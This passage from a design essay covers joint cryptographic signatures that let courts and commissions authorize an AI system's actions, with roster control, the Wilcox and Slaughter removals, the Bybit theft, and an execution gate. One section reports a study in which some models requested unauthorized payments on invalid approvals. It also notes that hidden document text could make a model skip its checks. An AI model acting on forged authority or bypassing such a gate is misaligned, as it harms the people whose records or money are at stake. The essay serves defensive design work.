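Requiring fewer keys makes it easier for the body to sign an order and for a thief to forge one. Suppose there are three keys and that, when an order is due, each is independently usable with probability 95%, while a thief independently has a usable copy of each with probability 1%. If all three keys are required, the body can sign with probability 0.95^3, or 85.7%, and the thief can forge an order with probability 0.01^3, or one in a million. If any two are enough, the body can sign with probability 0.95^3 + 3 × 0.95^2 × 0.05, or 99.3%, and the thief can forge an order with probability 3 × 0.01^2 × 0.99 + 0.01^3, or about 3 in 10,000.

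| Keys required | Body can sign | Thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring two keys instead of three makes forgery about 300 times as likely, but it exposes only about 0.03% of orders to forgery and keeps about 13.5% from being blocked. On these figures, requiring all three keys is better only if a forged order does more than about 450 times as much harm as a blocked one. That may be true of an order to delete a whole database, but hardly of one to correct an address.

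A commenter on Schneier's post proposed giving the IACR five trustees and requiring any three of them. On the figures above, this is better than two of three in both respects. An association can appoint more trustees fairly easily, but a court cannot add two judges to a panel to improve its key management. The court also cannot freely raise the requirement from two keys to three, because that would give an outvoted judge a veto.

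All of these calculations assume that key failures and thefts are independent. The sticks in Basel show how misleading this can be. If each of three sticks fails in 5% of votes and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 votes. If the failures share a cause, such as a bad batch, a wrong setting or a person with access to all three sticks, all three may fail together as often as a single stick does.

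A shared weakness matters even more for theft. If all three judges use the same phone model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief can break into every phone of that model, the risk of forgery is at least 1 in 1,000 whether the rule requires two keys or three. Requiring the third key lowers the total risk only from about 1.3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the body still fails to sign 14% of the time. The judges would gain more by using devices from different manufacturers and keeping their backups in different buildings.

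## Who decides who is a member

A thief who can't steal two judges' keys can try to add two of his own keys to the roster. If he succeeds, the gate will accept his signatures as those of two judges, however well the real judges guard their devices.

### Control of the roster

A joint signature protects a body only as well as the body protects its roster, the list of keys whose signatures the gate accepts. Members come and go, so somebody must be able to edit the roster. If one person can do this alone, she can add as many keys as the threshold requires, keep the private halves herself, and sign orders without the other members.

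To forge an order of the nine-member commission, an official needs five keys of her own on the roster. Raising the threshold to nine doesn't help, because her computer can generate nine keys almost as quickly as five.

In the earlier example, a thief with a 1% chance of holding each judge's key had about a 0.03% chance of forging an order that needed two of three judges' signatures. If one official's key can change the roster, and the thief has a 1% chance of holding that key too, the risk of forgery rises to 1.03%, about 35 times as high. Requiring all three judges to sign lowers it only to 1.00%. Requiring two of three officials to sign each roster change, with the same 1% risk for each official's key, lowers it to about 0.06%, even if orders still need only two judges.

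Somebody still decides who is a member when a body uses a shared threshold key. The gate holds one public key and no list of members, but somebody chooses who receives shares when the group reshares its key, and somebody can replace the public key on the gate. A body could freeze its roster forever, but it would lose the ability to act as its members left.

Control of membership can be legitimate, since presidents and parliaments lawfully choose commissioners and judges all the time. The official who enters a new judge's key should only record that choice, and the danger is that the official ends up making it instead. The US removals of commissioners in 2025 raise a harder problem. Everybody knew what the president had done, but judges disagreed about whether the commissioners were still members.

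### Gwynne Wilcox's removal and returns

On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, the chair of the National Labor Relations Board, by email. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wilcox v. Trump*, her term ran until 2028, and the statute allowed a president to remove members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing. Trump alleged neither and held no hearing. The Board needs three members for a quorum, the rule at issue in *New Process Steel*. Her dismissal left only two, the National Law Review (2025) reports.

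Wilcox sued. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wilcox v. Trump* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell declared the dismissal "null and void" and found that Wilcox "remains a member". The government appealed, and over the next five weeks different judges suspended that ruling, restored it and suspended it again. A gate that followed the courts would have had to change its roster each time:

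| Date | Event | Should the gate have counted Wilcox's key? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | The president dismisses her | Disputed |
| 6 March 2025 | Judge Howell reinstates her | Yes |
| 28 March 2025 | Three appeals judges suspend the reinstatement | No |
| 7 April 2025 | The full appeals court lifts the suspension | Yes |
| 9 April 2025 | Chief Justice Roberts suspends the reinstatement again | No |
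| 22 May 2025 | The Supreme Court extends the suspension | No |
| 5 December 2025 | An appeals panel rules that the president could dismiss her | No |
| 19 October 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear her appeal | No |

Her status changed or came into doubt five times in 72 days, and a court order supported her membership on about 24 of them. The other two members' keys were valid throughout, but they could authorize an order only while hers counted too. After the ruling of 7 April, the law firm Proskauer's *Full DC Circuit Restores Status Quo Ante for a Second Time* (2025) noted that the Board had regained its quorum for the second time. The Board lost its quorum again two days later.

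For the first 38 days, no court had ruled. The statute and a 1935 Supreme Court precedent favoured Wilcox, while the president claimed a constitutional power to dismiss her. A cautious setting on the gate would have marked her key as disputed and held every order that depended on her. The Board had only two other members and could not make orders without her, so this would have had the same effect as accepting the dismissal. Counting her key would have favoured Wilcox just as clearly. No setting would have been neutral, so somebody with legal authority should choose the default before such a dispute begins.

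The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Wilcox* order of 22 May kept a dismissed officer out of her post for the rest of the litigation. The majority wrote that letting her keep exercising executive power risked more harm than keeping her out, even though her dismissal might prove unlawful. It also wanted to avoid the "disruptive effect" of repeatedly removing and reinstating her. A gate's designer would value that stability, but the National Law Review pointed out that the order left the Board without a quorum for the foreseeable future.

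Wilcox's reinstatement on 6 March depended on the people she had sued. Howell ordered the Board's new chair and his staff to give Wilcox the access and equipment she needed to work. If his staff had also run the roster, they would have had to add her key. A gate that accepts roster changes from signed court orders avoids this dependence. The published order ends with a time stamp and Howell's name, apparently an electronic signature, so a program might have been able to verify it. But a person would still have had to read it, because the heading names the chair as Marvin Kaplan while the instructions address "Mark Kaplan", and a program that searched for an exact match would not have found him.

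Under the terms in the Supreme Court's *No. 24A966* docket, the suspension of Howell's order would end automatically if the Court declined to hear Wilcox's appeal. A program might also wrongly treat the order as back in force at that point, and return Wilcox to the roster on the day her last appeal failed. The order could not take effect again, because the appeals court had reversed it in December.

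It is also unclear how to treat an order that the Board might have issued on 8 April with Wilcox's vote. Her key was valid that day under a court order then in force, but the later ruling implies that the president had lawfully removed her in January. The gate should accept such an order for routine matters and record which version of the roster, and which court decision, it relied on. If the order is irreversible, the gate should wait until the dispute over the member's status is settled. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) observes that reinstating Wilcox after more than a year could instead have cast doubt on what the Board had decided without her.

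### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump also dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. That left only the commission's two Republicans, although nobody had forged or miscounted a vote.

Bedoya later resigned, and a district court ordered that Slaughter be allowed to continue her work. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. The Court ruled for the president by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that officers who exercise it do so on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC exercises such power because it writes binding rules, decides cases in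 its own proceedings and sues companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the same protection for the FTC.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes Justice Sotomayor's dissent. She objected that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal, that the majority had left out inconvenient evidence from the founding period, and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice. She predicted "chaos" for lower courts and agencies because the majority had not explained how far its rule extended.

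The Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Supreme Court left open whether this applies to judges on specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, and on the same day it upheld the protection from such removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court voted five to four to let one governor, Lisa Cook, stay in office during her lawsuit.

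Lawyers interpret the end of Wilcox's case differently. The National Law Review article on the Supreme Court's refusal says *Slaughter* clearly covers the Labor Board. Another National Law Review article, *End of the Line* (2026), notes that a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. The difference hardly matters for a gate at present, because the appeals court's decision against Wilcox stands either way.

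The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25-332* shows that the Court had also asked the parties whether a federal court may prevent a person's removal from public office at all. The official summary of the decision does not include an answer. Until the Court settles this, a gate's designer cannot be sure that a court order like Howell's, which reinstates an officer, will always be a lawful reason to restore a key.

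For the FTC itself, a gate has to stop counting a commissioner's key once it receives an authentic dismissal from the president, even if he gives no reason. Joint signatures then protect the commission from thieves and disloyal staff but not from the president, who cannot sign for the commissioners but can dismiss those who refuse to sign. Congress has given independent agencies powers to make rules and judge disputes, and Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too".

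The president still can't fill the seats alone, because the Senate has to confirm his nominees. Dismissals only shrink the roster, and whether that helps him depends on how the voting rule counts. Suppose a five-member commission is split three to two and Congress requires four votes, one of the possible responses that the Congressional Research Service describes. The majority then needs a vote from the other side. If the president dismisses both opponents, the three who remain still can't reach four. But if the rule asks for two-thirds of the members in office, the three supporters can suddenly act alone. A gate that counts against a fixed number of seats gives the president less reason to dismiss opponents, although he can still use dismissals to paralyse the commission. (The Service notes that many commissions have no quorum requirement in their statutes at all.)

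### Who should approve a roster change

Letting the executive edit the roster is simple, and for removals from the FTC it matches the law. But if the White House could also add keys without anyone else's signature, it could seat commissioners whom the Senate had never confirmed. This is worse for a court, because the government is often a party to the case. In the benefits case, the agency that has to delete the 4,000 records belongs to the executive. An official there could remove Judge A from the roster on the morning she is due to sign, or add two judges who don't exist and use their keys to reverse the order.

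A court's registry is a better editor for the court's own roster, because it knows who the judges are and has no stake in the benefits case. However, the registry usually answers to the chief judge, who may also assign judges to cases. A single clerk's key would also again be enough to forge any order. A registry could keep a commission's roster too, and in the Wilcox case it could have applied each court order as it came. But for the first 38 days, when the dispute was most open, there was no order to apply.

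Existing members could instead approve each change to the roster. Each new roster would need signatures from five members on the previous one, and the gate could check this chain of signatures back to the commission's first roster. An outsider would have to steal five keys to insert a false member, the same number needed to forge an order.

If current members must sign to admit a new one, they may have an interest in refusing. Suppose a commission needs five signatures to admit a member and is split five to four. One of the five retires, and the government lawfully appoints someone who will vote with the other side. The remaining four, who are about to become a minority, can refuse to sign. That leaves the other four one signature short, and the lawful successor stays off the roster indefinitely. In a cabinet, ministers who had just lost an election would have to admit the people who beat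 them.

Members could also use this power to expel colleagues. If a majority of current members can remove the others, five of the nine can expel four, three of the remaining five can expel two, and two of the last three can expel one. After three valid majority votes, two people control what was a body of nine. Requiring five signatures for every removal, however many members are left, stops this after the first vote, because the five who remain could expel another member only with that member's own signature. But if one of the five then dies or resigns, the remaining four cannot provide the five signatures needed to admit new members.

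When Wilcox left the Labor Board, two members remained. If admitting a new member had required signatures from three existing ones, those two could never have admitted anyone. The Board had four members again by October 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The body needs a fallback way to appoint members when too few remain to approve new ones. But if the president could fill seats alone whenever the commission lost its quorum, he could dismiss members until it lost its quorum and then choose all their replacements. The fallback should therefore drop only the existing members' approval and keep every outside consent that the law normally requires.

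The last option is for several institutions to sign each change. For a US commission, the president would sign the appointment, the Senate's secretary would certify the confirmation, and a registry would check that the new key belongs to the appointee. A thief with only one institution's key couldn't add anyone. The Senate could still refuse to confirm anyone until the commission lost its quorum, but existing law allows that deadlock even without the gate. The law gives the registry no say in the choice, so if it refuses to certify a lawful appointee, it should have to give reasons within a few days. A court should also be able to order the change in the registry's place.

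In general, it seems best to have each membership change signed by the institutions that the law already involves in it. Existing members should receive notice of each change and time to challenge it in court, but no veto. Additions and removals need different rules, because a new member can usually wait a week for her key to take effect, while a stolen key has to stop working within minutes. The registry, acting alone, could suspend a stolen key for a few days, provided that this does not lower the number of signatures an order needs. An abusive suspension could then block an order but not authorize one.

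Somebody also has to decide which institutions may sign roster changes, and that list needs protection too. This chain of authority ends with whoever set up the gate under the law that authorised it. The list of institutions changes far less often than the membership, so the legislature can reasonably make the process for changing it slow and public.

### One registrar with a seal

An alternative design needs no roster. The members vote as usual, and a registrar or secretary checks the result and certifies it with an institutional seal, which is a digital signature that belongs to the body rather than to a person. The gate therefore holds only one public key. In US appeals courts, the clerk already plays a similar role for paper orders.

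The design has advantages. A registrar can see who is in the room, knows that an abstention is not a vote against, and can ask a lawyer whether a recusal breaks the quorum. Members don't need to look after keys or learn new software. In the Wilcox case, nobody would have had to change the gate's settings.

But the question of who is a member, which arises at the gate, would also have arisen for the registrar. On 10 February 2025 the Board's secretary would have had to decide whether the votes came from three members or from two members and a private citizen, while working under a chair whom Wilcox was suing. Under this design the roster still exists in the registrar's files or memory, and whoever can dismiss the registrar can influence it.

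Both designs have a single point of failure if one person controls the seal or edits the roster alone. A stolen seal is more dangerous than a stolen roster key, because the thief can immediately order the AI system to delete the records. A thief with the roster key has to add false members before signing as them, and the body can require a waiting period between the two steps.

That waiting period causes little disruption because membership changes rarely. If nine commissioners serve six-year terms, the roster changes about three times in two years. The officials who approve changes can keep their keys offline in a safe and let each new key take effect after seven days. A court that issues 2,000 orders a year has to keep its seal within reach every working day, and a week's delay on each order would make many of them useless. The court could split the seal's key among several clerks to protect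 it from a single thief or dishonest clerk, but the members would still depend on the clerks to report their votes correctly.

The gate could require both the members' signatures and the registrar's seal. This would stop a registrar from inventing a majority, and a thief with enough members' keys would still need the seal. But the registrar could hold up any order by withholding the seal, so the law would have to set a deadline and name someone else who can seal the order. The seal alone seems good enough for an order to correct an address, since the members can reverse a false order when they notice it. Requiring the members' own signatures and keeping a well-guarded roster are worth the extra work when the order is to delete 4,000 records.

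### Public logs and witnesses

An official who can edit the roster might add five false commissioners, sign an order in their names and remove them an hour later. A public log is meant to expose this. Each entry contains a version of the roster and the digest of the entry before it. If somebody deletes entry 12, the digest in entry 13 no longer matches the entry before it, and anyone who kept a copy of the log can prove that the history has changed.

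The operator of the log could still show the gate a history that includes the false commissioners and show everyone else one that leaves them out. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016), by Ewa Syta and colleagues, introduced a protocol called CoSi to address this problem. Independent witnesses must see and sign each statement by an authority before anyone's software will accept it. For a commission's roster, the witnesses might be universities, newspapers, political parties and foreign courts.

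CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree. The statement travels down the branches, and each witness checks it and contributes to a joint Schnorr signature. The contributions are added together on the way back up, so the authority at the top receives one short signature and a list of any missing witnesses. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds. The gate can check the result without contacting anyone, which matters if an attacker controls its internet connection.

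For a roster, 15 witnesses would do. If the gate requires eight of them to sign and each signs only one version 12, two conflicting versions cannot both pass. Eight and eight make 16, so at least one witness would have had to sign twice. With a requirement of seven, the operator could collect seven signatures for each version from different witnesses. (In 2019 Manu Drijvers and colleagues showed that CoSi's way of combining signatures was open to the parallel-session forgery that FROST's binding factors prevent. With only 15 witnesses, a plain list of signatures avoids the problem.)

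A witness's signature means that the witness saw the roster and found no obvious error in it, not that the members hold office lawfully. Witnesses could have signed a roster without Wilcox on 27 January 2025 and one with her on 6 March, and both signatures would have been accurate records of what they saw. Her dismissal was public, so exposing it would have changed nothing. If witnesses tried to judge the law instead, eight of the 15 could block a lawful appointment by refusing to sign, which would give unelected witnesses a veto over appointments like the Senate's.

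The log also exposes a false roster too late if the gate accepts new rosters immediately. If five false commissioners appeared in the log at 2:00 a.m., the AI system could delete the records on their orders at 2:05, hours before the real commissioners saw the entry. A seven-day wait before a new roster takes effect would give the real commissioners time to notice the false names. Each member's device can watch the log and raise an alarm, but somebody must also have the power to stop the change. A judge outside the commission could order a short suspension. The gate would accept this order on her signature alone, because it only keeps the old roster in force a little longer.

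## How an AI system would check a joint order before acting

Even if the roster is accurate and Judges A and C have signed an order to delete the 4,000 records, the gate still has to check that the AI system is about to do exactly what they ordered and that the order is still in force.

### From the order to the deletion

A gate can compare an action with an order only if both are exact. An order to "delete the records the agency had no right to collect" leaves the choice of records to whoever carries it out. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) specifies a gate for high-risk AI actions that accepts only a complete action, in which every detail that affects the result has one fixed value. If the AI system later picks or changes a target, that counts as a different action and needs a new decision. The deletion order would therefore name the database and the operation,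 and contain the digest of a file that lists the 4,000 record numbers.

The check could then run like this:

1. The registry's software puts the order into a standard format, so that the same content always gives the same digest. Otherwise even an extra space would change it.
2. A and C sign the order on their own devices.
3. The AI system sends the gate the order, the signatures and the action it proposes. It has no access to the database yet.
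4. The gate computes the digest of the proposed list of records and compares it with the one in the order. If the system has added a 4,001st record, the two differ.
5. The gate fetches the roster, the panel's assignment and the voting rule from the court, not from the file that the AI system sent.
6. The gate counts the valid signatures from different members of the panel. It also checks that the order has not expired and that nobody has used it before.
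7. The gate marks the order as used and releases the deletion in one indivisible step, or it refuses and records why.

Fetching the roster separately prevents a simple fraud. A thief could send a file containing three of his own keys, a rule that any two are enough, and two valid signatures. A gate that relied on the file alone would accept it.

Repeating an order to delete something does no harm, but repeating an order to pay someone does. If the panel orders the agency to pay the claimant $500, anyone who kept a copy of the order could submit it again next month, and the signatures would still verify. The gate therefore needs to keep a list of the orders it has used. If two copies arrive at the same moment, a badly written gate might check the list for both before recording either one, and accept both. Wu and colleagues tested for this in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous requests to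 use a single permission. Exactly one request succeeded in every trial. Their test program was a small demonstration for money transfers, so the result doesn't show how an agency's real systems would behave.

In the same design, when the gate accepts an order, it issues a permission for that one action and checks the current conditions again before letting the system use it. If the gate accepts an order on Monday and the system tries to act on Thursday, the gate considers any relevant changes in between. It blocks the action if evidence is missing, expired or contradictory. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also has the gate refuse any action while it cannot reach its record storage.

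Wu and colleagues separate a root policy, which the operator cannot weaken, from an operational policy, which can only add conditions. A court could put the requirement for two judges' signatures in the root policy, and the agency could then add technical conditions but not reduce the number of signatures. This protects against wrongful deletion, but the agency, which lost the case, could still wrongfully delay the order by adding a condition that is never met. The root policy should therefore also limit the kinds of conditions an operator may add.

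### Why the model does not check its own orders

If a language model runs the signature-checking program itself, text that an attacker has hidden in a document might cause it to skip the check or ignore the result.

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's requests can differ from what a gate lets through. They wrote artificial office tasks, such as paying a $100 expense claim. The model received a message that the claim was approved, but could not see the official record. Each task had two versions that looked the same to the model, but the approval was real in only one of them. The model could request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. If it requested the payment, the gate program checked the signed proof of approval before any simulated money moved.

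In one experiment with 48 tasks, Zhu and colleagues supplied invalid proofs. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, but Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The gate carried out none of the requests, but Zhu and colleagues had programmed it to reject invalid proofs, so the experiment is evidence about the models rather than the gate. Without the gate, Nemotron and Llama would have made many unauthorized payments.

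Models can notice some defects. When the text showed that a proof was out of date, GPT-5.4's requests to act fell by 73 percentage points and Claude's by 40, but Llama's fell by 3. A model that only reads the text cannot detect a signature that fails to verify, because it looks like any other string of characters. In an earlier experiment, a signed delegation of authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to request the action, whether the claim behind it was true or false.

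A gate also cannot detect a false claim if enough signers support it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks. Every false claim led to an action when the attacker controlled enough signers, and none did when the attacker controlled too few. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about models in general, because only Llama had passed the preliminary checks, and those checks also screened for the expected behaviour. The study cannot show how often such failures happen in practice, because all the tasks were artificial and a planned experiment covering the whole chain from message to action failed its quality checks.

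The study also found that, under a two-of-three rule, Claude took the action in only 0.8% of the cases in which the claim was true. A gate can only block actions, so it cannot make a model carry out a lawful order that the model fails to act on. A court would need another way to ensure compliance, such as a deadline after which the system must report to the registry.

The gate protects the records only if there is no other way to delete them. If the AI system also has an administrator's password, it can bypass the gate. The gate should therefore be the only software with the credentials for deletion, and it should run on a machine that the AI system cannot change. Wu and colleagues say their specification cannot guarantee this, because it depends on each installation. In the benefits case, the agency's technicians could probably create another way to delete the records, so the court may want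 someone outside the agency to run the gate, or at least inspect it.

### EP-QUORUM in detail

EP-QUORUM, the company draft with the signed refusals, sets out this kind of check for several approvers. It is still an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement. The version of September 2026 has a policy file with a handful of settings, which the three-judge panel could fill in as follows:

| Setting | Meaning | Possible value for the panel |
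|---|---|---|
| mode | Whether members must sign in a fixed order | threshold (any order) |
| required | How many must approve | 2 |
| approvers | Who may approve, and in what role | Judges A, B and C |
| distinct_humans | Whether the approvers must be different people | true |
| window_sec | Longest time in seconds between the first approval and any later one | 604,800 (seven days) |
| ordered_chain | Whether each approval must build on the one before | false |

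Each approver signs with a device that first confirms who is using it, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN, and every signature must cover the digest of the same action. The approvers must have different keys as well as different names, so that an official who has registered one phone under two names cannot approve twice. If any signature in the file is invalid, the whole file fails, even if the valid signatures would have been enough. A clerk could delay an order by adding an invalid signature, but anyone could remove it and submit the file again.

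The person who initiates an action cannot approve it. In a company, this rule stops an employee from approving her own payment. But judges write the orders they vote on. If the software listed a judge as the initiator because she had uploaded the draft, her vote would not count, so the court would have to list the registry or the AI system as the initiator.

Ordered mode would suit the German patent office, where every member of a panel signs and the chair signs last, but not a majority vote. If the policy lists A, then B, then C and requires two approvals, A and B can approve the order, but A and C cannot, because the second approval must come from B.

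Schrock had to repair the ordered mode in September because approvers could sign out of order without being detected. In earlier versions, each approver after the first also signed a digest of the form that the previous approver was going to sign, but that form exists before anyone signs it. In the RSA example from the start, the digest of the deletion order is 4 and A's signature is 16. C could include the 4 in his own form and sign on Monday, before A signed on Tuesday, and the file would look as if A had gone first. Under the repaired rule, C's form must contain a digest of A's completed approval, which includes her signature, 16. With real key sizes, only A can produce that number, so C has to wait for her.

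The repair proves that C's approval depends on A's, but not that C looked at A's approval or when either of them signed. Schrock does not claim a formal proof for the new method. The three programs that check the test cases agree, but they come from one team and share a repository, so if the team misunderstood the rules, all three could contain the same error.

By default, all approvals must fall within a 15-minute window (900 seconds). This might suit two bank employees who release a payment together, but an order that Judge A signs on Monday morning and Judge C on Wednesday morning would be rejected. A court can lengthen the window, but this also gives a thief more time to get the one other signature he needs once A has approved.

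The window also depends on the times stated in the approvals, which may be wrong. If C signs on Wednesday but his device records the time as Monday, ten minutes after A's approval, the check passes. For judges, a long window with time stamps from an independent service seems better than a short one with times from the signers' own software.

### Other proposals, and whether anyone uses them

Two other proposals from 2026 add joint approval to schemes designed for one approver. In one of them, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a person signs a token that records what an AI agent may do. For joint approval, a second person signs another token that contains the first token's identifier, and the verifier checks both. This works when two named people must both approve, but they have to sign one after the other. Dalugoda plans to add approval by any M of N people in a later version.

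*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes the Accountability Proof Block, which applies when an AI agent has stopped and a person must decide whether it may continue. The joint version is a signature list, in the terms used here. At least k of n registered people each sign the same evidence and the same decision, and the verifier counts each person once. In tests that required two signatures, none of 2,000 attempts with a single key succeeded.

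No court, commission or cabinet appears to use joint signatures yet to authorize an AI system's actions, and commercial agent software offers little that would help them do so. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examines ten systems for running AI agents and finds none that produces an approval record an outsider can verify. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

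### The theft from Bybit

The closest large-scale experience with joint approval comes from cryptocurrency, and it includes an expensive failure. On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit was moving a large sum of ether between its own accounts. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign off, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Zhou approved what looked like a routine transfer. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called to tell him the ether was gone.

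The approval had given attackers control of the account, and they took about $1.5 billion. The FBI (2025) holds North Korea responsible. The attackers had broken into the outside company whose software Bybit used for approvals, and Bybit (2025) said they had tricked its signers into approving a malicious transaction. A specialist quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, said the screen showed a legitimate transaction and the signers approved without checking the full details on the separate devices that held their keys.

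The required people signed and their signatures were valid, so nobody had to forge a signature or steal a key. A check that only counted signatures would have let the transaction through. Requiring five executives instead of three might not have helped, because all five would have seen the same false information.

A valid signature shows which text a key signed, but not what its owner saw on the screen. A dishonest server could show Judge A an order for 4,000 records and Judge C an order for 400 while both sign the digest of an order for 40,000. Schrock acknowledges a similar risk and suggests that in ordered mode each approver should see what the earlier ones decided. That may expose a discrepancy, but it may also lead a judge to defer to colleagues who have already approved. A court with secret votes could not allow approvers to see earlier decisions.

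As with FROST, each judge's device should therefore display the text it is about to sign, not a server's summary. The judges should also use software from different suppliers. If A and C see different numbers, or if either sees a number the panel did not agree on, they can stop before signing. A waiting period also gives B and the parties a chance to notice a wrong number, but only if they check the final action through other software, since another day of checking the same screen would have helped Bybit's executives little.

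A judge may misunderstand an order even when it is displayed correctly. She may read the number of records without realising that the list includes people who never joined the lawsuit. A gate also cannot detect that somebody threatened her family.

### Tired signers and dishonest ones

If the gate requires signatures too often, members stop reading what they sign. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes this "approval fatigue" in software that asks users to approve an agent's actions, but does not measure how common it is. The remedy it describes is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them, then block some, allow low-risk ones automatically, and send the rest to a person. Suppose the benefits agency's AI system corrects 200 addresses a day. At one minute each, a judge who had to approve every correction would spend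 more than three hours a day doing so, and would probably pay less attention when the deletion order arrived.

Schrock points out that more signers can make this worse, because each may rely on the others. As an invented example, suppose a judge who knows she alone is responsible misses a mistake in an order 20% of the time. If three judges each assume that a colleague has checked, and each misses the mistake 90% of the time, the probability that all three miss it is 0.9^3, or 73%. Three signers therefore don't necessarily catch more mistakes than one careful reader.

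Schrock proposes recording how long each approver had the request open before signing. An approval after two seconds would be evidence that the approver had not read the order. For a court, this evidence is weak. A judge who has worked on the order for three weeks may need only a moment to recognise the final version. A careless judge may leave the request open without reading it. Whoever runs the approval software also produces the records, and could alter them unless somebody signs them. It would be more useful to have one judge, in rotation, compare the final list with the judgment and sign a statement that she did so.

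Every version of the scheme fails if enough members collude, and Schrock forbids implementers of EP-QUORUM from calling it collusion-proof. Individual signatures still record whose keys approved the order, which may deter some people.

### From a judgment to a list of records

Most judgments describe the records they cover instead of listing each database entry. The panel might order the agency to delete "all records collected without consent after 1 January 2024". Someone has to translate this into record numbers, and that involves legal questions. A claimant may have consented to the collection of her address but not her medical history, or one record may cover two people, only one of whom consented.

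Wu and colleagues' procedure starts only after someone has turned the instruction into a structured form, and a match with that form does not prove that the form captures what the person meant. If the AI system does the translation and then acts on it, the panel's signatures give authority to a form that no judge has seen.

The AI system can still help by drafting the list. The agency and the claimant would each get a copy and a few days to object, and the panel would decide any dispute and sign the digest of the final version. A judge won't read all 4,000 entries, but she can check a random sample. If 40 entries are wrong, a sample of 100 will miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss them all about 4% of the time. For a deletion, the larger sample seems worth a day's work by a law clerk.

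Questions will also come up later, for example if the system finds that 12 of the listed records have been merged with others since the panel signed. It should leave those 12 alone and ask the panel, which has to answer in the same signed form as the order. If the system accepted an email from Judge A as a clarification, one person could again command it in the panel's name by calling a new order an explanation of the old one.

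### Standing orders

A body cannot sign every small step separately. The electoral commission, for example, might want its AI system to remove voters from the roll whenever the register of deaths shows they have died. But EP-QUORUM ties each set of approvals to one exact action. Wu and colleagues leave broader approvals, which would cover several possible actions, to a later extension.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a document for this purpose, called a mandate. It resembles the emergency delegation to a single judge, but it names the AI agent as the delegate and specifies which actions need fresh approval. In that proposal one person signs the mandate, whereas a commission would adopt it under its normal voting rule. The gate then checks each removal against the mandate and the register of deaths.

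If the mandate allows 50 removals a day, the system could still remove 12,500 people in 250 working days, or 50 people a day from a single district just before an election. *Bounded Agents* checks each action against a running total and against forbidden combinations with earlier actions. The commission could set a yearly limit as well as a daily one and forbid any removals in the last month before a vote.

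*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots, would allow advance approval only for low-risk actions during one mission, and would require a separate approval for each high-risk action. According to the paper, waiting for people to respond may take longer than any of the cryptography, so there will be constant pressure to widen a standing order. If an electoral register confuses two people with the same name, the seemingly routine removal of a dead voter could remove a living one, who may find out only at the polling station. A safer mandate would let the system mark the entry and write to the address, but require the commission's signatures to remove it. The commission could sign one list of removals a month.

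A standing order can also remain in force after the majority that adopted it has gone. This is normally correct, since the order belongs to the commission, not to the members who voted for it. But a new majority must be able to withdraw it quickly, so the gate should look up whether the order is still in force before each removal, not only on the day it takes effect.

### Orders that a court suspends or reverses

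Suppose A and C sign the deletion order on Monday and the gate accepts it on Tuesday. On Wednesday an appeals court grants a stay, which suspends the order while the court considers the case. The AI system is due to delete the records on Thursday. The signatures of A and C are still valid, and nothing in the signed order shows that it is suspended.

A person who wants the records deleted could keep the stay from reaching the gate, just as a clerk could hide a new panel assignment. Immediately before acting, the gate should therefore require each court's registry to provide a signed statement, valid for one hour, that no stay exists. An attacker could then delay the deletion by disabling a registry's server, but could not cause one that the appeals court had forbidden.

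When a stay ends, the system should check the order again before resuming. In the design by Wu and colleagues, a permission that the gate has revoked can never become valid again, so the gate would keep the order on file during the stay, then repeat all its checks and issue a new permission. Those checks matter because an order does not always take effect again when a stay ends, as Gwynne Wilcox's case against her dismissal showed. A person at the registry should confirm that the order is in force.

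A stay can also arrive partway through the deletion. If the system deletes the records in 40 batches of 100 and the gate checks for a stay before each batch, a stay that arrives after the 15th batch saves 2,500 records. The gate then needs 40 separate permissions under one order and a record of which ones the system has used. Batches work less well for an action that makes sense only as a whole, such as moving all the records to a new system. In that case, the order should require the gate to wait until the appeal deadline has passed.

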